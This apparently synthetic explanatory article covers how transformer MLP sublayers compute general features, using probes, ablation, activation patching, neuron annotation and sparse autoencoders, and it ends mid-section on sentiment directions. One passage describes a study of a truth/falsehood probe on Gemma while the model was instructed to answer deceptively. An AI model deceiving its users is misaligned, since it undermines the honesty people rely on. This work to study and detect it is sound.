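# MLP sublayers in language models and the general features they compute: sentiment, negation, truthfulness and others

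## How an MLP sublayer works and how its role is tested

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. A transformer passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each with two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between tokens. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) sublayer, which many papers call the feed-forward layer, then transforms each token's vector separately.

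In a standard transformer, the MLP sublayers hold about two-thirds of the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. But for some years interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside neural networks, studied them less than the rest of the model. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, complained that most of the literature dealt with the other third. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, left MLPs out of their small test models and reported "much less success" in understanding them.

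Someone reading a film review notices properties that belong to no single word, such as a hostile tone, a "not" that reverses the word after it, a false claim, or the use of French. Language models represent properties like these too. Researchers have mostly studied one property at a time when asking how far the MLP sublayers compute them and what those sublayers can be said to store. The answers rest on fairly simple arithmetic.

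### The residual stream and what attention brings in

Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write its update at layer i as

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where a(i) is the output of the attention sublayer, m(i) is the output of the MLP sublayer, and r(0) is the token's starting vector, its embedding. No sublayer overwrites the stream. Each one computes something from it and adds the result, so information stays there, as Elhage and colleagues point out, until a later sublayer actively cancels it. After the last layer a final matrix, the unembedding, turns the stream into a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and the model draws the next token from those scores.

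The embedding of "terrible" contains no information about the words before it. Attention heads, the parallel units of an attention sublayer, add this context by copying information from the streams of earlier tokens into the stream of the current one. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give the example of "bank", which on its own suggests a financial institution. The model needs information from nearby words such as "water", "mud" and "fish" to interpret it as a riverbank.

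An MLP sublayer applies one fixed function to the vector at each position separately, so the vector at position 7 does not affect what the MLP computes at position 8. It can therefore compute a contextual property only from information that attention, in the same layer or an earlier one, has already brought to that position. In models that generate text, attention uses only the current and earlier positions, so the combined meaning of "not terrible" can form at "terrible" or later but never at "not". An experimenter who looks for it at "not" will not find it.

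### The equations

The plain MLP takes a vector x from the residual stream (after a normalisation step that rescales it) and computes

MLP(x) = W_out f(W_in x + b)

W_in and W_out are matrices, b is a vector of offsets, and f is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. The simplest choice for f is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative numbers to zero. Some versions add a second offset vector at the end, which is the same for every input.

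The same computation looks more informative as a sum over neurons, the hidden units between the two matrices:

MLP(x) = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + … + a_n v_n, with a_i = f(k_i · x + b_i)

Here k_i, the i-th row of W_in, is the neuron's input vector. Its dot product with x measures how far x points in that direction and, together with the offset, determines whether the neuron fires. The number a_i is the neuron's activation. The neuron's output vector, v_i, is the i-th column of W_out. It is fixed after training, so the neuron can vary only how much of that vector it adds. Geva and colleagues call k_i the "key" and v_i the "value" because they interpret the sublayer as a kind of memory.

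An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. The model that Geva and colleagues studied has a 1,024-dimensional stream and 4,096 neurons per layer. At this ratio, with a stream of d dimensions, the two MLP matrices hold 8d² parameters per layer and attention holds 4d², so the MLP has two-thirds of the total.

Most current models use a gated MLP instead. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, took an older idea, the gated linear unit, and put it into the transformer's MLP sublayer:

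MLP(x) = W_out ( f(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_in x) )

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. As a sum over neurons this is again a_1 v_1 + … + a_n v_n, but each activation is now a product of two readings of the input:

a_i = f(g_i · x) × (k_i · x)

where g_i is the i-th row of W_gate. If f is the function Swish(z) = z σ(z), with σ the S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, the design is SwiGLU; with the similar function GELU it is GeGLU. Three matrices cost more than two, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, to keep the comparison fair. The gated versions predicted missing text slightly better (a log-perplexity of 1.636 for SwiGLU and 1.633 for GeGLU, against 1.677 for ReLU, where lower is better). He offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". The design spread anyway. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA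 and Qwen among the model families with SwiGLU, and Google's Gemma 2 has GeGLU, according to *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025).

A ReLU neuron can only add its output vector or contribute nothing. A gated neuron can also subtract the vector, because the ungated reading k_i · x may be negative. Inspecting only the texts with the highest activations can therefore miss part of what a gated neuron does, since the texts with the most negative activations may have a meaning of their own. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) uses this ability to subtract as the starting point of its classification.

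A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single MLP with many MLPs, called experts. A small router picks a few experts for each token, and the layer adds up their weighted outputs. The output is still a sum over neurons, but neurons in unchosen experts contribute nothing.

### A worked example with two neurons

Suppose the residual stream at a word has two axes, N and S. N is 1 if a negation precedes the word and 0 otherwise. S is the word's sentiment, +1 for "great" and −1 for "terrible". S comes from the word's embedding, while N has to come from an attention head that attends to a "not" earlier in the sentence.

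In this example, the MLP has two plain neurons. Neuron A has the activation ReLU(N − S − 1.5) and adds 3 times that activation to S. Neuron B has the activation ReLU(N + S − 1.5) and subtracts 3 times that activation from S.

| Words | N | S before | Activation of A | Activation of B | S after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| terrible | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| great | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| not terrible | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
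| not great | 1 | +1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

For "not terrible", N − S is 1 + 1 = 2, which exceeds the threshold of 1.5 by 0.5. A therefore outputs 0.5, and three times that raises S from −1 to +0.5. In the other three cases N − S is 1 or less, so A stays at zero. B mirrors A, with N + S reaching 2 only for "not great". Each neuron in effect detects negation combined with sentiment of one particular sign.

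The ReLU is necessary here. Without it, the new sentiment would be a linear function of the two axes plus a constant, pN + qS + r. The values for "great" and "not terrible" would then add up to p + 2r, because the S terms cancel. The values for "terrible" and "not great" would also add up to p + 2r. But the first two values should both be positive and the other two both negative, so the sums would need opposite signs, which is impossible for any choice of p, q and r. Adding more linear layers does not help, because several linear maps in a row are equivalent to a single linear map.

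A linear map can get three of the four cases right. The function S − 1.5N subtracts a fixed amount for "not", which works for "not great" but scores "not terrible" below "terrible". A model with that shortcut would do well on most negated praise, which is a reason to test negated criticism too. The need for a nonlinear step also does not rule out attention as the place where the flip happens, since attention weights earlier tokens nonlinearly.

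With gating, one neuron is enough. Suppose its gate vector reads N, its input vector reads S, and its output vector is about −2.05 along S. Without a negation, the gate is Swish(0) = 0 and the neuron adds nothing. With one, the gate is Swish(1), about 0.73, and the neuron adds roughly −1.5 times S, which turns −1 into +0.5 and +1 into −0.5. Gerstner and Schütze call this geometry "conditional depletion", because when the gate opens, the neuron pushes against whatever it finds along its input direction. In their example, the neuron reverses a prediction of the word "review" if the context calls for a verb. They examined the weights of 12 models with gated MLPs and found such neurons mainly in the middle-to-late layers of some of them. The opposite type, conditional enrichment, which strengthens what it finds, was far more common in the early-middle layers of all 12. Trained models therefore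 contain neurons with the required geometry, but we can't tell from the weights alone whether any of them handle negation.

### General features and the units that carry them

The S axis in the example is a feature. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as a human-interpretable property of the input that the model's activations encode. On the token "dog", for example, a model may encode "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". A feature often corresponds to a direction in activation space, where a position further along the direction means more of the property, or stronger evidence for it.

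A superordinate feature is a feature for a general category that covers many specific words or contexts. Examples are "French text" and "negative sentiment", which covers "terrible", "dreadful" and "a waste of two hours". The term is uncommon, and researchers more often call such a feature "abstract", "high-level" or "semantic". Geva and colleagues had annotators separate "shallow" patterns, such as a recurring phrase, from "semantic" ones, such as a recurring topic. Beckmann and Queloz describe a feature for transit infrastructure in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes.

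A feature should meet two conditions before it is labeled with a category, which Beckmann and Queloz call sensitivity and specificity. To be sensitive, it should respond across inputs that have little in common besides the category. A neuron that fires on the word "terrible" and on no other insult fails this test because it detects only a word. To be specific, the feature should stay low outside the category. Beckmann and Queloz observe that, without this second check, a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge might turn out to be a feature for bridges or for famous landmarks.

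Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they fire on several inputs that seem unrelated rather than representing one feature each. One disputed explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, which causes some interference. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that this can happen in very small networks. They trained one to represent five features in two dimensions. It kept only the two most important features when the features were present most of the time, but represented more when they were rarely present.

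Researchers try to undo the overlap with two tools. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite a vector of activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, with a penalty for using many features at once. A transcoder has a similar structure but is trained to predict an MLP sublayer's output from its input. Researchers often train SAEs on the residual stream, where a feature could have come from any earlier sublayer, whereas a transcoder approximates the computation of one particular MLP.

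### Three tests

The claim "the MLP computes sentiment" can mean several things. The experiments behind such claims fall roughly into three groups, which test whether the property can be read from the activations, whether an MLP produces it, and whether the model uses it.

A probe tests for readability. Researchers run the model on labelled texts, save the vectors from one layer, and train a simple classifier to predict the label from the vector (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). If the classifier does well on new texts, the layer contains information about the property. In the worked example, a linear probe for the corrected sentiment (positive for "not terrible", negative for "not great") can classify at most three of the four cases correctly before the MLP, and all four after it. This increase is much more informative than a single high score after the MLP would be.

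This works only if the probe is simple, because a more powerful probe, such as a small MLP, could combine N and S itself and score four out of four before the model had combined them.

The logit lens is a related way to read a vector. It multiplies an intermediate vector by the unembedding matrix and lists the tokens that vector promotes. The method needs no training, but in some models it is unreliable in the early layers, and it shows only what bears directly on the next word. Rai and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "English translation for nourriture is" with "food". The model may well have represented that "nourriture" is French, but the logit lens would be unlikely to show it.

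To find out whether an MLP produces a property, researchers can start from the sum over neurons. If u is the direction of the feature, neuron i moves the residual stream along u by a_i (v_i · u), and adding up these numbers gives the sublayer's whole contribution along u. For "not terrible", neuron A contributes 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and neuron B contributes nothing. The result is exact, provided that u is the right direction.

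The usual next step is ablation, which sets an activation to zero or to its average to see what the model can no longer do. With A at zero, "not terrible" stays at −1. With A at its average over the four cases, 0.125, A adds 0.375 for every input, and "not terrible" ends at −0.625, still negative. Averages are generally the safer choice, because the rest of the network may never have received a zero there, in which case some of the damage comes from the unfamiliar value. An average can also be unfamiliar. Rai and colleagues note that if a unit's normal activations lie on a circle, their mean lies in the empty centre. Another option is to substitute the activation from a different real text.

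Ablation can show that a component mattered, but only the decomposition shows what that component wrote. Removing the attention head that supplies N, for example, would also abolish the flip, although that head computes no sentiment. Ablation can also miss a component's role. If two neurons do the same job and either one suffices, ablating one of them may change nothing.

Activation patching is the standard method for testing whether the property affects the model's output, and it takes three runs. In the example from Rai and colleagues, the model first processes "The capital city of France is" and then "The capital city of Italy is", while the experimenter records the activations. In the third run, the model processes one of the prompts again with a single activation replaced by its value from the other. If an Italian activation in the French prompt moves the answer away from "Paris", that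 component was necessary. If a French activation in the Italian prompt brings "Paris" back, it was sufficient, at least to some degree. Rai and colleagues recommend measuring the difference between the logits of "Paris" and "Rome", because a component that raises both equally doesn't change that difference.

Steering is a cruder method, in which the experimenter adds a vector to the activations, or raises chosen neurons or features, and observes what the model writes. In the best-known case, recounted by Beckmann and Queloz, researchers at Anthropic held the Golden Gate Bridge feature of Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its normal maximum, and the model answered a question about its physical form by saying it was the bridge. Such a result shows that the direction affects the output, but it is weaker evidence about how the model ordinarily works, since no ordinary text drives the feature that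 high. Patching stays closer to ordinary operation because it uses values from real inputs.

### Why a readable property may be neither produced nor used

A good probe score can come from the probe itself. Many properties go along with particular words, so a probe with enough training examples can memorise which words carry which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) repeats this warning. The standard safeguard is a control task, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. Researchers give each word type a random label, train the same probe on those labels, and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. By this measure, linear probes tend to do well and more complex ones badly. Belinkov adds that the method suits properties of words, but that it is less clear how to apply it to properties of sentences. This is a problem for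 testing truthfulness, tone and the scope of a negation, which are all properties of more than one word.

Even if the information is in the vector, the MLP may not have put it there, because the residual stream carries everything forward. In the worked example, a probe can read N after the MLP, although attention wrote N and neither neuron changed it. Showing that the MLP produced the information requires comparing the stream before and after the sublayer, or examining the neurons' outputs.

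A probe can find information in a model's activations that the model does not use. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy in which every training example had the same value for some linguistic property, so the property was useless for the model's task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the model's activations. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar and colleagues used a probe to locate information about a property, removed it from the activations, and measured how much worse the model did at its main task. They found that how well a probe predicts a property need not match how much the model depends on it.

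The same gap appears in newer models, particularly for parent categories. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) looked for directions that link a concept to its parent category. These relations were linearly readable in all four models studied. In Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, the directions also had a fair amount of control over the predicted words, but in Qwen3 14B they often had little, even where probe accuracy was reasonable.

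In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a single probe that distinguishes true from false statements in the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They tested it while the model was instructed to answer deceptively. They decomposed the residual stream at layer 20 into 16,384 SAE features and ranked the features twice, once by their alignment with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to them. The two rankings shared only two of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200. Ablating features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Ablating features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%.

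On held-out statements the contrast was smaller, 12.2% against 8.5%, with random features still at 1%. The probe's own features therefore do affect the model's answers, but less than their rank would suggest. In a set of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from True to False and four from False to True. The ablation pushed the model towards answering False and did not make it more accurate. Because the ablations were done in the residual stream, they also do not show which sublayers wrote the features.

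Vectors that fail the probe test can still affect a model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, the vectors at the objects' positions influenced the model's answer, although a linear probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, the probe read the count accurately from the vectors at the same positions, but they no longer influenced the answer.

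## What the neurons of a small language model respond to

One way to find out what an MLP neuron represents is to collect the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what they share. Geva and colleagues did this with a model that Baevski and Auli had trained on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles with more than 100 million tokens. The model is small by current standards, with 16 layers, 247 million parameters and 65,536 ReLU neurons in its MLP sublayers.

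### The 25 strongest texts for each neuron

The researchers sampled ten neurons from each layer, 160 in total. They ran the model over every sentence of its training text and recorded each neuron's activation for every prefix. "I love dogs", for instance, has the prefixes "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". For each neuron they kept the 25 prefixes with the highest activation.

Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25 prefixes. They described each pattern and labelled it as shallow (wording) or semantic (topic). They found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average, and between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted at least one pattern.

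One neuron in layer 5 shows how weak the support for an annotation can be. Of its 25 prefixes, 21 end in the word "press". In some a player has to press a button, in others somebody talks to the press, and one is about a wrestler's "Gorilla press", so the neuron seems to track the word rather than any of its meanings. The annotator recorded that as a shallow pattern, but also noted a semantic one, "press/news related", which passed the threshold of three although it fits only four of the prefixes.

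### From last words to topics

Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, where the prefixes that activated a neuron often just shared their last word. A neuron in layer 1 fired on prefixes ending in "substitutes", whether the sentence was about art, German military service or a footballer coming off the bench. Semantic patterns dominated from layer 10 upwards. One neuron in layer 13 responded to unfinished time ranges, such as opening hours that break off after "to", and one in layer 16 responded to text about television shows, though the passages had no obvious wording in common. Some neurons combined both kinds of pattern, such as one in layer 6 that responded most strongly to military text ending in "base" or "bases".

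Unlike the "substitutes" neuron, the television neuron behaves as we would expect a general feature to, so it matters whether this ordering across layers is reliable. Geva and colleagues checked it without annotators. They took 1,600 neurons, deleted one token from each neuron's top 50 prefixes, and measured the change in activation. Deleting the last token had less effect in the upper layers, which is consistent with those neurons depending less on a particular final word.

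The evidence is stronger for the lower half of the network. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024) studied OPT, a family of ReLU models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They searched the first half of each network for neurons that detect between one and five particular tokens. A neuron qualified if those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and it fired at least 95% of the time when they appeared. The largest model has 5,351 such neurons, most of them for variants of a single word. This test is much harder to pass than the 25-prefix test because it covers all of a neuron's activations, not only the strongest. Voita and colleagues suggest that a model can reserve neurons for words because the number of words is limited, whereas fine-grained meanings far outnumber the available neurons. They had no equally strict test for topic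 neurons in the upper half.

The ordering could also reflect the residual stream more than the neurons. Early in the network, a token's vector has had few updates and is probably still close to its embedding, so a random direction there might well select texts with the same last word too. Geva and colleagues did not try random directions on the input side, so their result shows what can be read at each depth, but not how much of it the MLPs produced.

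### Whether the output vector predicts the next token

If a neuron works as a memory entry, its output vector should promote the words that tend to follow the texts that activate it. To test this, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to each output vector and compared the top-scoring word with the word that followed the prefix activating the neuron most strongly.

In layers 1 to 10 the two almost never matched. From layer 11 the agreement rate rose quickly, but it peaked at only 3.5% of neurons. A word picked at random from the vocabulary of about 270,000 would match 0.0004% of the time. This is a very weak baseline, because always guessing "the" would probably match thousands of times as often. A fairer comparison would have shuffled the output vectors among the neurons, so that common words kept their advantage.

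The match was better among the 100 output vectors that put the most probability on one word, 97 of which came from layers 11 to 16. For 46 of them, at least one of the neuron's top 50 prefixes continued with that word. A neuron in layer 15 had the top word "part", which followed 92% of its prefixes, including "owing in large". A neuron in layer 12 had the top word "jail", which followed only 4%, or two out of 50.

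The failure in the lower layers is hard to interpret. Those neurons may write in a format that later layers still have to convert, in which case the unembedding matrix is the wrong tool for reading them. They may also be doing something other than predicting the next word.

### An update as many small pushes

In the sequel, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) no longer required the output vector to match the next word. They asked only whether the words that an output vector promotes have something in common.

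Their reading follows from the sum over neurons. Let e_w be the unembedding vector for the word w. If the model had to predict from the stream x after neuron i had added its output, the probability of w would be

p(w | x + a_i v_i) ∝ exp(e_w · x) × exp(a_i (e_w · v_i))

The second factor is the neuron's push. Its size depends on a fixed score, e_w · v_i, which ranks the whole vocabulary in the same order for every input, and on the activation a_i, which varies with the text. Suppose the activation is 2, and the fixed score is 0.5 for "coffee" and 0 for "gravel". The neuron then multiplies the probability of "coffee" relative to "gravel" by e¹, or about 2.7. A full MLP update multiplies together thousands of such factors, most of them close to 1. (The formula leaves out the normalisation step before the unembedding; the researchers report that their findings hold with it included.)

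They sampled ten output vectors per layer from the same Wikipedia model and from the 12-layer version of GPT-2. Annotators saw the 30 top-scoring tokens for each vector and looked for a concept that at least four of the tokens shared. For example, one GPT-2 vector promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers" and "sushi", and another promoted units and quantities.

This time, as a control, the annotators also saw random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones. In the Wikipedia model, 55.1% of the top tokens for real vectors belonged to some concept, against 22.7% for random vectors. In GPT-2 the figures were 37% and 16%. For semantic concepts alone the gap was proportionally wider, at 24.9% against 4% in GPT-2, and the Wikipedia model's random vectors produced none. Concepts appeared in every layer, including the lower ones where the next-word test had failed. The two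 results are compatible, since a vector can promote food words without predicting the exact next word.

The output of a whole MLP sublayer was much harder to interpret than the individual vectors that make it up. Excluding punctuation and very common words, only 11.8% of its top tokens in GPT-2 fitted a concept. The vectors do affect what the model writes, at least when a researcher amplifies them. Amplifying ten vectors for harmless concepts made GPT-2's output less toxic.

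The researchers had guessed in their first paper that MLPs work partly by suppressing the leading candidate, but in their second they found mostly the reverse. In a 24-layer GPT-2, they took the ten largest pushes in a layer and averaged their effect on the leading word's score. When a word had just moved into first place for good, the mean effect was 1.3 and the strongest push in its favour averaged 8.5. When a word had just lost first place, the mean effect was 0.1, with pushes of similar size in both directions. Words therefore seem to lose the lead mainly because others overtake them. In the last few layers, however, some large pushes do lower the top candidate's score.

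Voita and colleagues found another exception by looking at the bottom of the ranking as well as the top. More than 80% of their token detectors have output vectors that point away from the tokens that trigger them. Such a neuron promotes likely continuations and also erases the current word, so a list of promoted words would miss half of what it does. This finding conflicts less with the 2022 result than it appears to, because the 2022 study tracked the leading candidate for the next word and this one tracked the word just read.

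### What top examples leave out

The original annotators described each neuron from 25 prefixes, so they saw only a tiny part of its behaviour. In a sample of 4,000 prefixes, Geva and colleagues found that a typical prefix activates between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. If that holds across the training text, an average neuron fires on at least ten million prefixes.

In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) describe neurons from their weights instead. Their method searches near a neuron's weight vector for directions whose vocabulary scores concentrate on a few tokens. It then hides those tokens and repeats the search, up to 50 times, so that a neuron with several unrelated roles yields several word groups. They wrote descriptions from these groups for 150 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and had a second language model judge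 which description better explained a given activation. On texts ranked 100 to 500 for a neuron, their descriptions won 63% to 69% of the comparisons against the best available descriptions from top examples. On the 100 strongest texts, they did about as well as descriptions from a simpler method that combined top examples and promoted words. Even rank 500 is high in a neuron's range, so this is a weak test of how well the descriptions explain lower activations.

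Annotators may also find patterns that reveal little about the neuron. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran a similar exercise on BERT, an older Google model, using four collections of text. Their "neurons" are the coordinates of the final-layer vector that summarises a sentence, not hidden units of an MLP. "Neuron" 221 seemed to detect questions about the meaning of songs when they used sentences from Quora. On Wikipedia it picked out events with dates, and in novels, people taking things from a coat or briefcase.

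Two annotators independently found a pattern in the top ten sentences for 80% of these coordinates and for 82% of random directions. This is partly because similar sentences have similar vectors, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction resemble each other. When the ten sentences were drawn at random, both annotators saw a pattern in 14% of the sets, and only one did in another 38%. A single annotator would therefore have reported a pattern in about a third of the random sets. In the 2021 study, each neuron had a single annotator, and all the texts came from Wikipedia.

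The finding that every neuron had a pattern is weaker than it sounds, because random directions might have shown patterns just as often. This does not mean that the "press" neuron's pattern is an illusion.

### Raw neurons and learned features on the same benchmark

By 2025 many researchers had moved from neurons to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) scored both on SAEBench, a set of automatic tests for SAE features. It treated each neuron's activation as a feature and the neuron's output vector as that feature's direction. The paper covered five models, including Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and used versions with random weights as a baseline.

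The table gives some of their scores for a middle layer of each model. The description score measures how well a language model can summarise a feature in words and then use that summary to predict where the feature fires. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that predicts properties such as sentiment from only a handful of features. The last column gives the share of the variation in the MLP's output that the features reproduce.

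| Features | Description (Gemma / Llama) | Probing (Gemma / Llama) | Variance kept (Gemma / Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-weight model | 0.68 / 0.66 | 0.80 / 0.84 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Raw neurons | 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.83 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Ten most active neurons | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.77 / 0.83 | 0.16 / 0.24 |
| SAE | 0.78 / 0.82 | 0.85 / 0.88 | 0.70 / 0.59 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that SAEs offer little advantage over raw neurons. The two score similarly, but so does the random model. On the description score, raw neurons cover only about 30% of the distance from the random model to the SAE in Gemma, and about 60% in Llama. Keeping only the ten most active neurons at each token nearly closes the gap, but discards most of the MLP's output. The description scores are also hard to trust. According to the paper, each test has 14 texts, two of which activate the feature, so answering "inactive"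 every time would score 0.86, higher than any description score in the table.

SAEs did clearly better at separating properties that tend to occur together, such as gender and profession (0.17 against 0.04 in Gemma), although Ye and colleagues warn that this measure is unstable. Neurons did better on a test of whether a simple concept gets split over several features, but the random model also did well on that test, so the result is weak evidence for neurons.

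For their human check, one author read the ten texts that most strongly activated each of 50 raw neurons and 50 SAE features from Gemma-2-2B, without knowing which were which. The author could make no sense of 36 neurons and 35 SAE features. Eight neurons and nine SAE features represented a concept, and the remaining six of each responded to surface patterns. The 2021 annotators found a pattern for every neuron, but a pattern had to appear in only three of 25 prefixes to count. With one judge and 50 examples of each kind, the difference between eight and nine is not meaningful, but the sample is large enough to suggest that most neurons in that layer have no obvious meaning at their highest activations.

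The scores were similar, but the features often differed. Ye and colleagues compared the neurons' output vectors with the features of a transcoder for the same MLP. They found a close match for 5.7% of the neurons and nothing even roughly similar for 41%. The transcoder may have split mixed neurons into cleaner parts, or it may have learned features that the MLP does not use, and the comparison does not show which.

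### Lookup or computation

The term "key-value memory" comes from an older kind of network that compares a query with stored keys and returns a weighted average of the stored values. The weights in that network must add up to one, so a larger weight on one entry leaves less for the others, and a good match can dominate. An ordinary MLP has no such constraint, and hundreds of its neurons fire at once. Geva and colleagues found that in at least 68% of cases, the top word of a layer's combined output was not the top word of any single neuron in it. When a neuron's top word did match the layer's, it was usually a very common word like "the" or "of". They suggest that individual neurons store the most frequent patterns and that other patterns require combining neurons.

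*MemoryLLM* (2026) argues that the key-value reading of MLPs also lacks the definite queries a lookup table needs, because researchers have to infer them afterwards from examples and manual annotation. It proposes a transformer redesigned to separate the MLPs from attention. Voita and colleagues found that some neurons respond to a token's position, regardless of the text. In the second layer of the smallest OPT model, ten such neurons together cover every possible position.

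Removing whole MLPs gives a rough idea of what they are needed for. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023) compared two versions of a question about coloured objects, one that required copying "brown" from the prompt and one that required changing it to "Brown". Removing 24 MLP sublayers from Bloom, a large open model, reduced accuracy by 17% on the copying version and by 73%, to 1%, on the other. MLPs evidently matter more when the answer has to differ from the text. But removing a lookup table that stored "Brown" under "brown" would cause the same failure, so the result is consistent with both lookup and computation.

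Rahman, Din and colleagues (2026), in *The FFN as a Key-Value Memory*, used a synthetic task in which the network must calculate the answer and the input determines which operation to perform, such as adding numbers or taking the largest. The network could not do this with attention alone and needed the nonlinear MLP. In the MLP, they found separate groups of neurons for SUM and MAX, along with more general neurons that appeared to route information to one group or the other.

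Their main evidence is a double dissociation, a test borrowed from the study of brain injuries. Ablating one group of neurons damages one operation and spares the other, and ablating the second group does the opposite. A one-sided result could mean that one operation is more fragile, but the two-sided result rules that out. The experiment therefore properly tests whether the model uses these neurons for the operations, which the annotation studies did not. Rahman and colleagues still describe the MLP as a key-value memory, but the neurons in their experiment take part in a calculation, so the word "memory" applies only very loosely.

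The weakness of this evidence is that it comes from an artificial task far removed from language. The task involves two sharply different operations, which strongly favours separate neurons for each, but sentiment or tone may not divide so cleanly. Rahman and colleagues also report sparse, specialised neurons in DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, but the categories were nouns and verbs, which a model can often identify from the word itself.

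## Sentiment and emotion

Shortly before the transformer appeared, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, described a language model in which a single unit tracked sentiment. They had trained it to predict the next byte of 82 million Amazon product reviews, without sentiment labels. With a threshold on that one unit, they classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units. The model generated favourable reviews when they fixed the unit at +1 and hostile ones when they fixed it at −1, although some of the hostile reviews contained a compliment.

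This "sentiment neuron" was a memory cell in a recurrent network, not an MLP neuron. The network read text one byte at a time and carried its memory forward from each byte to the next. A transformer's MLP neurons are computed afresh at every token, so the sentiment neuron's closest equivalent in a transformer is probably a direction in the residual stream. The network was also trained on product reviews, where knowing whether the writer is pleased helps to predict almost every sentence. A model trained on general text may not concentrate sentiment so neatly in one unit.

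### One direction, found five ways

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of fairly small transformers. They filled the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it" with positive or negative words and recorded the residual stream at the adjective. From these vectors they computed a direction in five ways:

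- Mean difference subtracts the average negative vector from the average positive one.
- K-means sorts the vectors into two clusters without seeing the labels, and takes the line between the cluster centres.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the direction along which the vectors vary most.
- Logistic regression trains a linear probe and takes its weights.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) adjusts a direction until swapping values along it changes the model's answer as much as possible.

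In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the directions found by any two of the five methods had a cosine similarity between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. A random direction's similarity to them never exceeded 0.03. Some agreement was expected because all five methods used the same adjectives. K-means and mean difference would give identical results if the two clusters matched the labels exactly, though their actual similarity was 0.83. Still, the agreement shows that sentiment is the most prominent difference among these adjectives, since two of the methods found it without labels.

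To see whether the direction matters for the output, the researchers patched it alone. If x is the vector from one review, x′ the vector from a review of the opposite sentiment, and u the direction with length 1, the patched vector is

x_new = x + ((x′ − x) · u) u

In the worked example with the axes N and S, this would replace S and leave N unchanged. The table shows how often the patch reversed Pythia-1.4B's prediction, on the templates and on 460 pairs of phrases from real film reviews. The first column is for GPT-2 small and shows how accurately each direction labels words from ordinary web text. This accuracy covers only the words with the most extreme values and treats GPT-4's labels as correct.

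| Method | Web words labelled correctly | Template reviews reversed | Real reviews reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 80% | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| K-means | 78% | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 81% | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Logistic regression | 89% | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| DAS | 86% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Random direction | not tested | 0% | 0.6% |

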